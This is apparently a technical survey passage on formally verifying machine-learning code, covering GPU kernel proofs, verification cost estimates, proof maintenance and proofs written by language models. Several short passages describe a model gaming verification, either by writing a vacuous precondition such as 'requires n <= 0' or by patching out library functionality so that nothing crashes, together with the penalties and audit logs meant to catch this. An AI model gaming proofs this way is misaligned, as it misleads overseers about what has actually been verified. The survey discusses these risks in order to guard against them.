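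ProofWright handles only the CUDA features that VerCors supported at the time, which excluded the tensor-core instructions used in fast matrix kernels. Its successor, KernelArmor, adds many of the missing features to VerCors. On the same 100 kernels, it proved 89 safe and reported possible overflows in 10. Those kernels are simple, however, and ProofWright supports none of the 1,370 kernels in KernelArmor's newer collection. KernelArmor proved few of these safe. Of the 582 possible bugs it reported there, 311 were integer overflows and 175 were misaligned accesses. One pooling kernel computes `b * C + c` in 32 bits before converting the index to 64 bits, so the product overflows an `int` when b = 65,536 and C = 32,768.

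### Safety and equivalence together

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, an October 2026 study by Browne, Lee and Salvi, replaces the unchecked step. Ordinary compilers translate both the PyTorch program and the CUDA kernel into Lean. The TorchLean library defines the reference meaning of each PyTorch operation. A language model writes the kernel and its VerCors annotations. An SMT solver then tries to prove the two Lean versions equivalent, and if it fails, a second agent continues the proof. VerCors checks safety separately.

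The proofs use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which include a negative zero. One kernel replaced a number by zero only if it was strictly below zero, so it left negative zero unchanged, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns positive zero. Lean could not prove the kernel equivalent, and the model corrected it. The exponential function has no exact definition in Lean, so the proof treats it as an unknown function and assumes that PyTorch and CUDA compute it identically.

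The team chose 30 KernelBench problems that its compilers could translate, so the results do not show how the method would perform on arbitrary kernels. Each model had up to five valid rounds per problem, counting only rounds in which the compiler could translate the kernel. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each produced kernels that VerCors proved safe for 23 of the 30 problems. GPT-5.6 Terra passed both checks with the same kernel for 11 problems, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 22.

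| Kind of problem | Number | Safe: GPT-5.6 Terra | Safe: Claude Opus 5 | Equivalent: GPT-5.6 Terra | Equivalent: Claude Opus 5 | Both: GPT-5.6 Terra | Both: Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Reduction | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
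| All | 30 | 23 | 23 | 18 | 30 | 11 | 22 |

Both models proved safety for every elementwise kernel. Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 15 matrix problems but safety for only 8, so the safety annotations were the limit. GPT-5.6 Terra proved safety for 10 of them, but it usually failed to prove equivalence when a matrix multiplication had further steps. The paper reports that the two models verified safety on the same 23 problems, but in its own breakdown the counts differ for three of the four kinds. It also ran each model only once, so small differences mean little.

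A failed safety proof did not always mean the code was at fault. Claude Opus 5's first kernel for one of these problems was the matrix multiplication that VerCors rejected only because its annotations lacked the buffer sizes. Browne and colleagues report that repairs to the annotations alone were common with both models. Some of the kernels without a safety proof may therefore be safe.

### How the two proofs depend on each other

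The compiler that translates CUDA into Lean assumes that the kernel is safe and free of races. It replaces the threads with a sequential program, divided into phases at the barriers. A sequential version of the faulty `sum` would add the elements one after another and get the right total, so Lean could accept a kernel that loses additions on a real GPU. The equivalence proof therefore applies to the CUDA kernel only if VerCors rules out such races.

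Eight of Claude Opus 5's 30 equivalence proofs are for problems where no kernel passed both the VerCors and Lean checks. VerCors accepted no kernel for seven of these problems. For the eighth, a reduction, it accepted a kernel from a different round than Lean did. These eight proofs concern sequential programs that may not behave like the parallel ones.

The preconditions must match too. The compiler generates most of the Lean preconditions, such as array sizes and launch dimensions, but the language model writes the VerCors preconditions. The model had instructions to keep them weak, though nothing enforced this. If the Lean proof covers every length n but the VerCors contract requires n to be a multiple of 256, the Lean result for n = 1,000 depends on race freedom that nobody has proved. The combined guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy both sets of preconditions.

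### What lies outside both proofs

ProofWright and the Lean study verify CUDA source code, which a compiler and driver still have to turn into instructions for a particular GPU. A miscompiled bounds check would make a verified kernel unsafe. Donaldson recalls that audiences at his GPUVerify talks often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler. He and a student later tested compilers for OpenCL, a language similar to CUDA, with random programs and found more than 50 bugs, mostly in commercial products.

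Many fast kernels call Nvidia's libraries for matrix multiplication. KernelArmor gives these calls contracts that specify buffer sizes, alignment and permissions, so the proof fails if a buffer is too small. KernelArmor still assumes that the library satisfies the contract, as the LeNet-5 proof does for its stubs.

The proofs also cover only one kernel launch at a time. The CPU program usually continues while a kernel runs, and it may overwrite the input or start a second kernel on the same buffer. Large models also spread their tensors over several GPUs, which exchange data during the computation. The KernelArmor team used a test suite containing 23 programs with deliberate races. KernelArmor found all 14 races that occur within one launch and none of the nine that involve another kernel, another GPU, the CPU or a copy that the CPU starts. SuperCollider, which monitors programs as they run,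 found seven of those nine. It is the better tool for these cases, although it can find races only for the inputs and timings that occur during a run.

The last gap is that a GPU may make one thread's writes visible to other threads out of program order. Kernels that communicate only through barriers and have no races are not affected. In some kernels, however, one thread writes data and then sets a flag that another thread polls. If the flag becomes visible before the data, the second thread reads old values. A proof about such a kernel holds on the device only if the verifier's rules for flags and atomic operations match the hardware's behaviour.

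## How much code has been verified, and at what cost

The matrix, sparse and GPU kernels with published proofs are mostly a few dozen lines long, while the tensor library ggml has about 174,000 lines of C and C++. Larger verified programs outside machine learning are the best available guide to what a proof of a whole tensor library would take. People led the work on all of them, although AI agents now write proofs for one, Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt.

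### Five verified programs

| Program | Tool | What the proof establishes | Lines of code | Lines of annotation or proof | Lines written per line of code | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 operating-system kernel | Isabelle | The C code meets a full specification | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |
| Linux library functions | Frama-C with AstraVer | 25 of the 26 functions meet a full contract, two of them after small source changes | 26 functions | Not stated | 2.6 | Not stated |
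| JavaCard virtual machine | Frama-C with WP | No undefined behaviour, and applications stay isolated | 8,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 | 3.8 to 5 | Four years, staff not stated |
| Earliest-deadline-first schedulers | Frama-C with WP | The most urgent job runs next | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SymCrypt's SHA-3 and ML-KEM | Lean | The Rust code computes what the standard prescribes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

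seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved in Isabelle, a proof assistant, that the C code does what a formal specification prescribes. The usual figures go back to their paper of 2009, which attributed about 11 of the 20 person-years to seL4 itself and the rest to tools and libraries. Each 1,000 lines of C therefore took 1.3 person-years without the tools, or 2.3 with them. Few other projects publish a figure for labour.

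Thales, a smart card maker, needed a formal proof of its JavaCard virtual machine, which runs the card's applications, for the two highest levels of a security certification scheme. *Vérification formelle d'une carte à puce pour une certification Critères Communs* (Djoudi, Hána and Kosmatov, 2022) describes the first version, with over 7,000 lines of C, over 35,000 lines of ACSL annotations and over 50,000 proof obligations, nearly 99% of which WP proved automatically. By 2024 the code had grown to about 8,000 lines, but published counts of the annotations differ. *Automate where Automation Fails* (Correnson, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) gives over 30,000 lines, and *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) gives about 40,000.

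Most of the proof obligations in this project have little to do with memory safety. The main requirement is that one application must not read or change another's data without permission. An engineer states this once, as a condition on every write, and the Frama-C plug-in MetAcsl copies it to each place where the program writes. Fifty such properties expand into about 700,000 lines of generated ACSL. In Djoudi and Kosmatov's breakdown, the generated checks account for 58% of the obligations, handwritten annotations for 40%, and RTE's checks for run-time errors for 2%.

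Two per cent of the 80,000 obligations is 1,600, or one for every five lines of C. A proof of memory safety alone would need only these 1,600 and the handwritten annotations they depend on, such as the bounds on each object's position. The project's ratio of 5 is therefore probably too high for memory safety alone, but nobody has published a separate ratio for it.

Kuhse and colleagues, who verified schedulers that always run the job with the earliest deadline, report proof obligations instead of lines of code. There were 2,363 for the operating system RTEMS 5, 2,516 for its successor RTEMS 6 and 585 for FreeRTOS. These totals exclude the trees and linked lists that hold the waiting jobs, because the proof assumes that this code meets its contracts. WP's simplifier, Qed, proved between 67% and 73% of the obligations without a solver, and about 80% in the JavaCard project. Once the annotations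 are right, most obligations need no manual work, so people spend their time writing annotations and proving the few obligations that remain.

The SymCrypt work resembles numerical kernels most closely. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys. One step of ML-KEM updates an array of 256 numbers in three nested loops. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust function for this step into a Lean function that takes an array and returns a new one, and a theorem states that the result equals the one in the standard. The proof covers versions with x86 and ARM vector instructions, but it uses small hand-reviewed specifications for some of those instructions, much as WP uses stubs. The announcement gives no line counts.

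*The Dogged Pursuit of Bug-Free C Programs* describes two other Frama-C projects that are probably larger than the JavaCard proof. The French utility EDF showed that a 39,000-line shutdown system for nuclear plants has no run-time errors, but it used abstract interpretation rather than deductive proof. An avionics project with 3,315 C functions used deductive proof. The article gives no line count for it, but at the JavaCard project's average of 20 lines per function it would have about 66,000 lines. Airbus writes specifications for such software in a special language that compiles to ACSL, so the proof is part of the development process from the start.

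### Why the ratio varies

The table counts different kinds of lines. A line of ACSL states a fact that a solver tries to prove, whereas in Isabelle or Rocq people also write the steps of the proof. This partly explains why seL4 needed 23 lines per line of C while the JavaCard project needed at most 5. The Rocq proof of Appel's sparse matrix conversion needed 1,983 lines for 43 lines of C, a ratio of 46. Short programs can have high ratios because the proof has to develop the underlying theory no matter how little code uses it.

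In proofs that use solvers, the amount of annotation depends heavily on the property being proved. The `matmul` function annotated for memory safety has 20 lines of ACSL for 11 lines of C, a ratio of 1.8, or 2.2 with the lemma about indices. Efremov and colleagues print a fully specified Linux function that finds the first occurrence of a character in a string. It has 22 lines of annotation for 6 lines of C, a ratio of 3.7. Two of the twelve lines in its contract concern memory, and the rest describe the result when the character is present and when it is absent.

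Efremov and colleagues' average of 2.6 also excludes the proofs of their lemmas about notions such as string length. At that stage they had only checked that the lemmas did not contradict one another, and they proved them later. A ratio also does not count discarded drafts. They describe an earlier project on OpenBSD's string functions in which each contract was written three times, first from the C standard, then from the manual pages, and finally from the source code. The final version usually differed a good deal from the others.

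Linked data structures take more work to verify than arrays because it is harder to prove that a write leaves other memory unchanged. For two arrays, one `\separated` clause is enough, since a write inside one range cannot affect the other. A linked list instead occupies whatever memory the program reaches by following pointers from the first element, so the solver needs induction to show that a write to one list leaves another intact. Kuhse and colleagues found that the solver often failed to do this for FreeRTOS's lists. They added postconditions to the list operations stating that the other lists keep their properties, which made some contracts long.

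Strings can raise the same problem. A loop that copies a string writes to memory on each pass, and the proof must show that these writes don't change the length of the source string. That length is defined recursively, so the proof would normally need induction. AstraVer avoids the induction by first analysing which pointers can refer to the same memory and then placing the two strings in separate regions. This is valid only if callers never pass overlapping strings.

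Thales's proof represents the card's memory as a few large byte arrays, one for object headers and others for object data. A predicate states that every object lies within its array and overlaps no other object. The same condition applies to tensors that share a buffer in ggml. The kernels, which work on the numbers inside tensors, take less effort to verify than code that follows the pointers between structures in ggml's graph of operations.

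The ratio also depends on whether the programmers planned for a proof. seL4's developers designed it for verification from the beginning and, as Kuhse and colleagues note, reimplemented parts of it by hand for this purpose. Efremov and colleagues worked on the Linux code with few changes. They could not verify the character-class functions, even after rewriting the macros as ordinary functions, because the solvers failed on a table of 256 constants. Quantised kernels also use such tables, but a proof of memory safety needs only a table's length, not its contents.

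Between these extremes, teams change a little code. Kuhse and colleagues wrapped FreeRTOS's list macros in functions, because ACSL cannot attach a contract to a macro. They also wrote their own version of the hardware-specific layer, since the official versions for some processors contain parts of the scheduler in assembly. An inference engine has many hand-tuned versions of the same compute kernel, and a team would have to decide for each one whether to verify it as written or change it.

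### The size of the machine learning targets

The labour figures above allow a rough estimate for machine learning code. The seL4 project gives an upper rate of 2.3 person-years per 1,000 lines. The lower rate of 0.5 assumes that the JavaCard proof, which covered 8,000 lines, took one person four years of full-time work. The number of staff is not public, and four people would raise the rate to 2. The table multiplies each size by both rates, counting 220 working days in a year.

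| Code | Lines | Estimate at the lower rate | Estimate at the upper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded `nbytes` | 10 | 1 day | 5 days |
| Plain `matmul` | 11 | 1 day | 6 days |
| GGUF parser | At least 703 | 0.35 person-years | 1.6 person-years |
| ggml | 174,163 | 87 person-years | 400 person-years |
| PyTorch's C and C++ | 983,032 | 490 person-years | 2,260 person-years |

The parser figures are 0.703 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.703 × 2.3 = 1.6. The line counts for ggml and PyTorch come from Debian's listings and include code for hardware that a given user does not have. llama.cpp contains ggml and adds its own code for models and the server, so it has more lines than the ggml row shows. The ggml row includes the processor backend, which contains the kernels that run without a GPU.

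The true figures could fall above or below the estimated range. The estimates may be too high because both reference projects proved much more than memory safety. Tensor code also has many similar functions, so one index lemma can serve hundreds of loops. A team that verifies kernels for a year will get faster, and AI agents that write annotations could reduce the effort further.

The estimates for whole libraries are more likely to be too low than too high. Both rates come from sequential C programs, whereas ggml and PyTorch contain C++ templates, threads and vector instructions, which WP cannot handle. Djoudi and Kosmatov (2024), in *Proof of Security Properties*, still list union types and function pointers among the C features that their project needs the tools to handle better, and ggml calls its dot-product functions through pointers. The parser estimate also leaves out the work of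 rewriting the C++ file in C. For the smallest functions, a new team could easily spend more time learning the tools than doing the proofs.

ggml is about 20 times the size of seL4, and PyTorch's native code is 113 times its size. Nobody has led a deductive proof by hand at either scale in the projects described here, so multiplying a rate from 8,000 lines up to 983,000 is little more than a statement that the work is out of reach for an ordinary team. The estimate for the parser is firmer because its size is much closer to that of code people have already verified. A core of 2,000 lines, with the size calculations, the parser and a few plain kernels, would take between 1 and 4.6 person-years at the same rates.

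### What happens when the prover changes

Proofs also take work to maintain, even if the code stays the same. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, by the company's product chief (Ochem, 2026), describes code for copying memory that he had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. Newer provers find many proofs more easily, but they search in a different order and may miss some that an older version found.

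Ochem knew he would have to run the prover, give it more time on the checks that failed, and add or adjust assertions where that was not enough. He estimated that this would take several days and postponed it for years, until an AI agent did it in about an hour. This is a single small library, and his company benefits from such stories, but the changes are public.

Efremov and colleagues' solver comparison shows the same effect on a larger set of obligations. They ran two versions of the solver CVC4 on all 2,781 obligations for the Linux functions. Version 1.5 proved 2,761, up from 2,740 for version 1.4, but it proved fewer than the older version for five of the 26 functions. For four of those five, the older version had proved everything. A team relying only on CVC4 would have had to repair its proofs of `strcmp` and `strcat` after upgrading, although neither function had changed. Running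 several solvers reduces the problem, because another solver can often prove an obligation that one no longer can.

Proofs guided by hand are more fragile. The JavaCard proof needed over 800 saved scripts of interactive steps. Correnson and colleagues report that engineers often had to recreate these scripts when the code, the specification or the verifier changed, because a script refers to the exact form of the proof obligation. They consider intermediate assertions in the source code quite robust by comparison, although Ochem's proof relied on such assertions and still broke.

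Correnson and colleagues address this problem with strategies, each of which describes a pattern to look for and the step to apply when it occurs. One strategy looks for any 8-bit variable and tries all 256 of its values. Engineers spent about two days writing strategies, from which WP generated more than half of the scripts. Writing those scripts by hand would have taken about a month. A strategy is more likely than a script to still work after a small change, since it searches for its pattern again each time.

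### What happens when the code changes

Callers rely only on a function's contract, so changing the function's body requires new proofs for that function alone, while changing its contract affects the proofs of every caller. For example, changing what `ggml_nbytes` returns on failure would create new proof obligations throughout the library.

The RTEMS developers restructured some internal functions between versions 5 and 6 but kept the overall design, and Kuhse and colleagues could reuse many contracts. But for one group of functions that manage thread priorities, the number of proof obligations rose from 133 to 244.

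Machine time limits how often a team can rerun all its proofs. The proofs for RTEMS 6 take about seven minutes, but a complete run of the JavaCard proof takes about five hours even after two rounds of optimisation, which allows at most four runs a day on the same machines. A project with proofs that slow, merging changes all day, would have to check only the affected functions after each change and leave the complete run for the night. Microsoft regenerates the Lean models and reruns the proofs as the Rust code changes. When a proof breaks, someone has to find out whether the proof needs an update or the new code is wrong.

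An inference engine changes much more often than a smart card. The function that reads GGUF headers needed two security fixes within about eight months, not counting ordinary development. If developers changed the verified part of the parser once a month and each change took one to three days of proof repair, the repairs would take 12 to 36 days a year, which one engineer could do part-time. If all of ggml were verified and its developers merged ten changes every working day, the 2,200 changes a year would need 2,200 to 6,600 days of repair at the same rate, or 10 to 30 people working full time.

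Both change rates are assumptions, and a team can replace them with its own. In a copy of llama.cpp's repository, this command counts the past year's changes to the parser file:

```
git log --oneline --since="1 year ago" -- ggml/src/gguf.cpp | wc -l
```

The number of days per change is harder to predict, and many changes, such as a new error message, would need no repair.

Annotations also affect contributors who never run a verifier. At the JavaCard ratio of five lines of annotation per line of code, a 700-line parser would carry 3,500 lines of ACSL comments, and a contributor who edits a loop has to update its invariant or leave the proof broken for someone else. Djoudi and Kosmatov list organising so many annotations among the difficulties in certification, and their team used C macros to avoid repeating them. Microsoft keeps its Lean proofs outside the Rust functions, so developers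 can change the code without reading the proofs, but a verification engineer still has to repair any that break.

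## Proofs written by language models

Language models can do much of the work of writing and repairing annotations, because a verifier checks every annotation or proof they write. By the end of 2026, researchers had tried this on programs ranging from contest exercises to the compiled code of libraries such as zlib.

### Propose, check, revise

A model receives the code and proposes annotations or a proof. The verifier accepts them or returns an error, which the model uses to revise its attempt, and the process repeats. For the loop that clears the first column of a two-column matrix, the model might first propose the weak invariant 0 ≤ j ≤ 2n. A script passes the failed obligation and the solver's counterexample back to the model, which then proposes i ≥ 0 and j = 2i. WP now proves the write safe but cannot prove that j fits in an `int`. In the third round the model adds the upper limit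 on n as a precondition, and every proof succeeds. The script can run unattended and stop after a fixed number of rounds or at a fixed cost.

The model could also have ended the exchange with `requires n <= 0`. The loop body never runs under this precondition, so WP again proves every obligation, but the proof doesn't cover any matrix with rows. WP reports no error because it only checks the code against the contract. Verifying a caller would expose the mistake, because WP could not prove n ≤ 0 at the call. If no caller is verified, the mistake can go undetected.

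Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proof scripts one of the best uses of language models, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof the model makes up. He means the small checker inside a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, where the model writes the whole proof. With WP, the model writes only annotations, and an SMT solver searches for the proof. The solver is a much larger program, so there is more to trust, but it also rejects false invariants. The results of these checks are also useful in training. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that AI systems learn to write better Lean by trial and error.

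If engineers write the contract themselves and let the model add only invariants, assertions and lemmas, the model cannot weaken the claim to make it provable. ProofWright instead let the model write the contracts for its GPU kernels, and the October 2026 GPU study let the model write the VerCors preconditions.

### Early work on C

VeCoGen, a 2024 tool, uses a language model to write programs from contracts written by people. It takes an ACSL contract, an English description and some tests, then generates candidate programs and improves them until one meets the contract. It solved 13 of 15 programming contest problems from Codeforces, which need only short, self-contained programs.

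Little public C code comes with contracts, which makes it hard to evaluate language models that write proofs. CASP, a 2025 dataset, contains 506 pairs of C code and ACSL specifications extracted from public source files. Frama-C verifies the code in every pair against its specification.

Nested loops are difficult for language models even in short programs, as in the bubble sort example from Wu and colleagues, who built InvWeaver. When an inner-loop invariant is true but too weak, the verifier accepts the inner loop and reports a failure in the outer one, so the error directs the model to the wrong loop.

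A benchmark from January 2026 tests only whether models can prove the obligations. It uses Frama-C and Why3 to obtain obligations from real projects, including Linux, and states each one in Isabelle, Lean and Rocq. Models showed some promise but were far from what program verification needs. In the JavaCard project, people had to prove such obligations.

Galois, a formal methods company, built CNnotator, which uses a language model to write memory-safety annotations for C. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how one of the company's researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with proof assistants. The agent completed many complex proof steps alone, but the researcher still had to act as its project manager. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a proof about a mathematical model of the company's transaction rules took four person-weeks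 by hand in July 2025. The company now estimates that agents could do more than 95% of such a proof, but it has not repeated the work to check.

Models can also write the small programs that call the code under test. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) combines a coding agent with separate checks on the soundness and precision of these programs. The programs let existing verifiers expose past assertion violations in the C projects curl and libuv. Like AutoSOUP's unit proofs, they miss bugs if they allow too few inputs and cause false alarms if they allow too many.

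Cryptographic libraries are the next step up in difficulty, because the code is in production and the contract has to match a published standard. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, which starts from contracts for a library's public functions. It writes the internal functions' contracts and the proofs, which Verus, a verifier for Rust, checks. CryptoProver may not change the executable code. An internal contract that is too weak would be caught, because the proof of the public function would fail.

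CryptoProver produced a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a library that three people had needed five months to verify. It also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, which is stronger evidence of what the system can do alone because there was no earlier proof of that implementation to imitate. Two of the CryptoProver researchers also work for &Truth, a startup that builds software for this kind of verification.

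### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest collection of such proofs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and had its Claude models prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody wrote contracts for them. The specifications came from fuzz harnesses, the short functions through which a fuzzer sends its generated inputs to a library. A harness for a model-file parser could look like this:

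```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    struct header *h = parse_header(data, size);
    if (h) free_header(h);
    return 0;
}
```

The proof replaces the fuzzer's runs with a theorem about all inputs below a certain size.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes a pipeline called OSS-Verify. It first compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler adds two sanitizers, sets of checks that stop the program when it makes an invalid memory access or executes undefined behaviour. Proving that the program never crashes therefore also proves that none of these checks ever fails.

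The pipeline then combines the program with mathematical models of RISC-V and a Linux process to generate the theorem automatically. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places blocks in memory. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's small kernel checks it.

If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched program for Claude to prove. Claude could cheat by patching out functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. The finished proof covers the patched library, so users of the original release do not benefit until its maintainers adopt the patch.

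The pipeline produced proofs for 239 entry points, each with its own harness. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty here, because a proof about machine instructions has to follow each load, store and jump. But the proofs are too long to review by hand, so a reviewer has to read the harness, the theorem and the models of the machine and the operating system, and trust Rocq to check the proof.

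The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. According to RBC-Ukraine, one was a counter that fell below zero during decompression and could cause an out-of-bounds write. Another was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer is unlikely to find such a bug because it mostly tries small inputs. If the bug had required a slightly larger input, it would have fallen outside the theorem's bound. The pipeline can raise the bound, but Claude then has to prove the new theorem.

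RBC-Ukraine also reports Anthropic's caution that the proofs apply only to single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs in the modelled Linux. (A statically linked program contains all its library code in one file.) Lim and colleagues say that future work must reduce the number of tokens used to generate the proofs.

### A correct proof about a faulty library

A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and the theorem covers only that sequence. Lim and colleagues built a small library to show the consequence. A program opens a stream of bytes, reads from it in chunks and closes it. The read function limits each request to the length of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes that remain. On a 64-byte stream, a first read of 40 bytes works, but a second read of 40 bytes runs 16 bytes past the end.

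The harness for this library reads once and closes the stream. The first read from a stream is always safe, so the proof succeeds for all inputs up to 64 MB. The out-of-bounds read remains for any program that reads a stream twice, as programs normally do.

To see how much real harnesses leave out, the team examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the harness called 22.1% of a library's public functions, with 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON. This measure exaggerates the gap for parsers, since one call to a parsing function may run most of the code that handles untrusted data. But when a library's functions share state, the ones left out may be those that corrupt that state.

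Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats the input bytes as a list of instructions. One pair of bytes might mean "read 40 bytes" and the next "close". The harness skips any operation that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream, so every input corresponds to a legal program. Agents wrote these harnesses for the 29 libraries, and people checked them against the documentation. The harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions on average. The team also used them for ordinary fuzzing and found new bugs.

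No proofs exist yet for these harnesses, which the team has published as a challenge to others. A proof for a fixed sequence of calls can go through them in order from a fresh start, but a proof for arbitrary sequences needs an invariant that holds after every legal call, such as the fact that the position in the stream never exceeds its length. For a real library, the invariant has to describe linked structures and the ownership of buffers, and the agent has to prove it about machine code, which no longer contains the types and structures of the source.

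The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 public functions. A harness for so many functions would be too long for a person to review properly.

### AlphaProof Code

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of cooperating agents, on 10 November 2026. The agents verified a 64-bit ARM Linux binary of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption protocol of the Signal messaging app. The theorems are much stronger than crash freedom and cover the secrecy of messages, the authentication of the parties, and the protection of other messages after an attacker has obtained some keys.

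According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first wrote Lean definitions of the ARM instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. The protocol-level reasoning took 1.2 million lines of Lean, and another 5.3 million lines, about four-fifths of the proof, connect it to the individual instructions in the binary. This larger part has to cover memory accesses, because a proof that an instruction sequence computes the right result must establish which address each instruction reads or writes.

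DeepMind's researchers write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on Gemini wrote the proofs, then audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. The project took four weeks.

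UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis, so the four weeks do not account for all the labour. DeepMind did not disclose the cost. It found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified.

To test whether the system could tell faulty code from correct code, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of libsignal. In both cases, the agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. An agent working on a tensor library could similarly prove that a particular shape leads to an out-of-bounds write.

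According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions. That is under half a per cent of the Lean code, but three times as long as seL4's C code. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts.

Knowing what to prove also made a large difference in an experiment on finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests on 21 known logic bugs in four libraries, including SQLite and zstd. In one method, the researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to write an informal proof, without a proof checker, that the code was correct. If a step failed, the model was to use it to construct an input that triggers the bug. The model found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the violated rule from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers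 supplied the rule.

An agent doing ordinary code review found 11 bugs without the rules and 20 with them. An agent's review may therefore be better for a first search, and a checked proof becomes worthwhile when a team wants to know that no bugs are left. Later models recalled most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing any code, so the counts may overstate how well the methods work. Memorization less easily explains the effect of supplying the rules.

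### Parsers, kernels and threads

None of the 32 libraries with public proofs is a machine learning library, but several do the same kind of work as a GGUF parser. These include the JSON parsers cJSON and simdjson, msgpack-c for the MessagePack binary format, and tinyobjloader, which loads 3D shape files. The other 91 libraries have no public proofs.

Several of the JSON libraries are written for C++, which is a useful precedent for the GGUF parser. These proofs are about the compiled program, so an engineer would not have to rewrite the parser in C before verifying it.

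The 64 MB bound matters less for a parser than the size of model files suggests. These files can take many gigabytes, but most of that is weights, and a harness could give the parser only the header. The overflow in `gguf_init_from_file_impl` came from sizes declared in the header, where a few bytes are enough to declare an enormous tensor.

Size calculations need more than the standard theorem. The unguarded `nbytes` returned 64 for a tensor of 65,600 bytes, but it did not crash. A harness that only calls it would therefore have a valid proof. The harness has to compare the result with the exact size:

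```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    size16 v[5];
    if (size < sizeof v) return 0;
    memcpy(v, data, sizeof v);
    for (int k = 0; k < 5; k++)
        if (v[k] == 0) return 0;
    uint64_t exact = v[0] + (v[1] - 1ull) * v[3]
                          + (v[2] - 1ull) * v[4];
    size16 r = nbytes(v[0], v[1], v[2], v[3], v[4]);
    assert(r == 0 || r == exact);
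    return 0;
}
```

The variable `exact` is at most about 8.6 billion, so it fits in 64 bits. With the values 4, 16, 1025, 4 and 64, the assertion fails for the unguarded function and holds for the guarded one. The same pipeline could prove that the assertion holds for every input to the guarded function, since a failed assertion is also a crash. Some existing harnesses already contain such checks, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

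Much of llama.cpp's interface is more like the stream in Lim and colleagues' example than a parser. A program loads a model, evaluates several batches, discards part of the key-value cache, saves the rest and restores it later. A harness that evaluates one batch would not run any of the code that causes the state-restore faults. To cover them, a harness would have to generate sequences of calls, and the proof would need an invariant about the cache.

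This approach transfers less well to numerical kernels, because a theorem for inputs below 64 MB can miss faults that appear only in very large tensors. `matmul` first overflows an `int` index when the output has more than 2³¹ elements, but a harness that fills its matrices from the input can supply at most 16 million elements. The harness could avoid this limit by allocating large matrices itself and leaving their contents unspecified.

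A kernel compiled for the modelled RISC-V machine may use its plain C version, in which case the vector versions remain unproved. DeepMind's ARM model is closer to the hardware many people use, and the company is publishing its specifications and proofs. A team could start from these definitions and add any vector instructions its kernels need.

The Anthropic and Theorem model does not include threads, so a proof could cover ggml running with a single thread but not the llama.cpp server faults. Verifying GPU kernels would need a formal model of a GPU, but the machine models in both projects describe ordinary processors. Proofs about CUDA kernels therefore still depend on tools such as VerCors.

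The remaining uncertainty is repair, because these proofs can break whenever the binary changes. If the GGUF parser changed once a month, one entry point would need twelve new proofs a year, each perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines long. An agent would write them, so they would take computing time rather than engineers' time. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared dependencies as an open problem, and a tensor library that merges several changes a day would depend on such reuse.

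## Checking what a finished proof covers

When a verifier reports that it has proved every obligation, a reviewer still has to find out which obligations it generated, what it assumed and which program it analysed. Reading the proofs helps little, and the longest are too long for anyone to read, so the reviewer concentrates on the contracts, the command line and the build.

### Can any input satisfy the contract?

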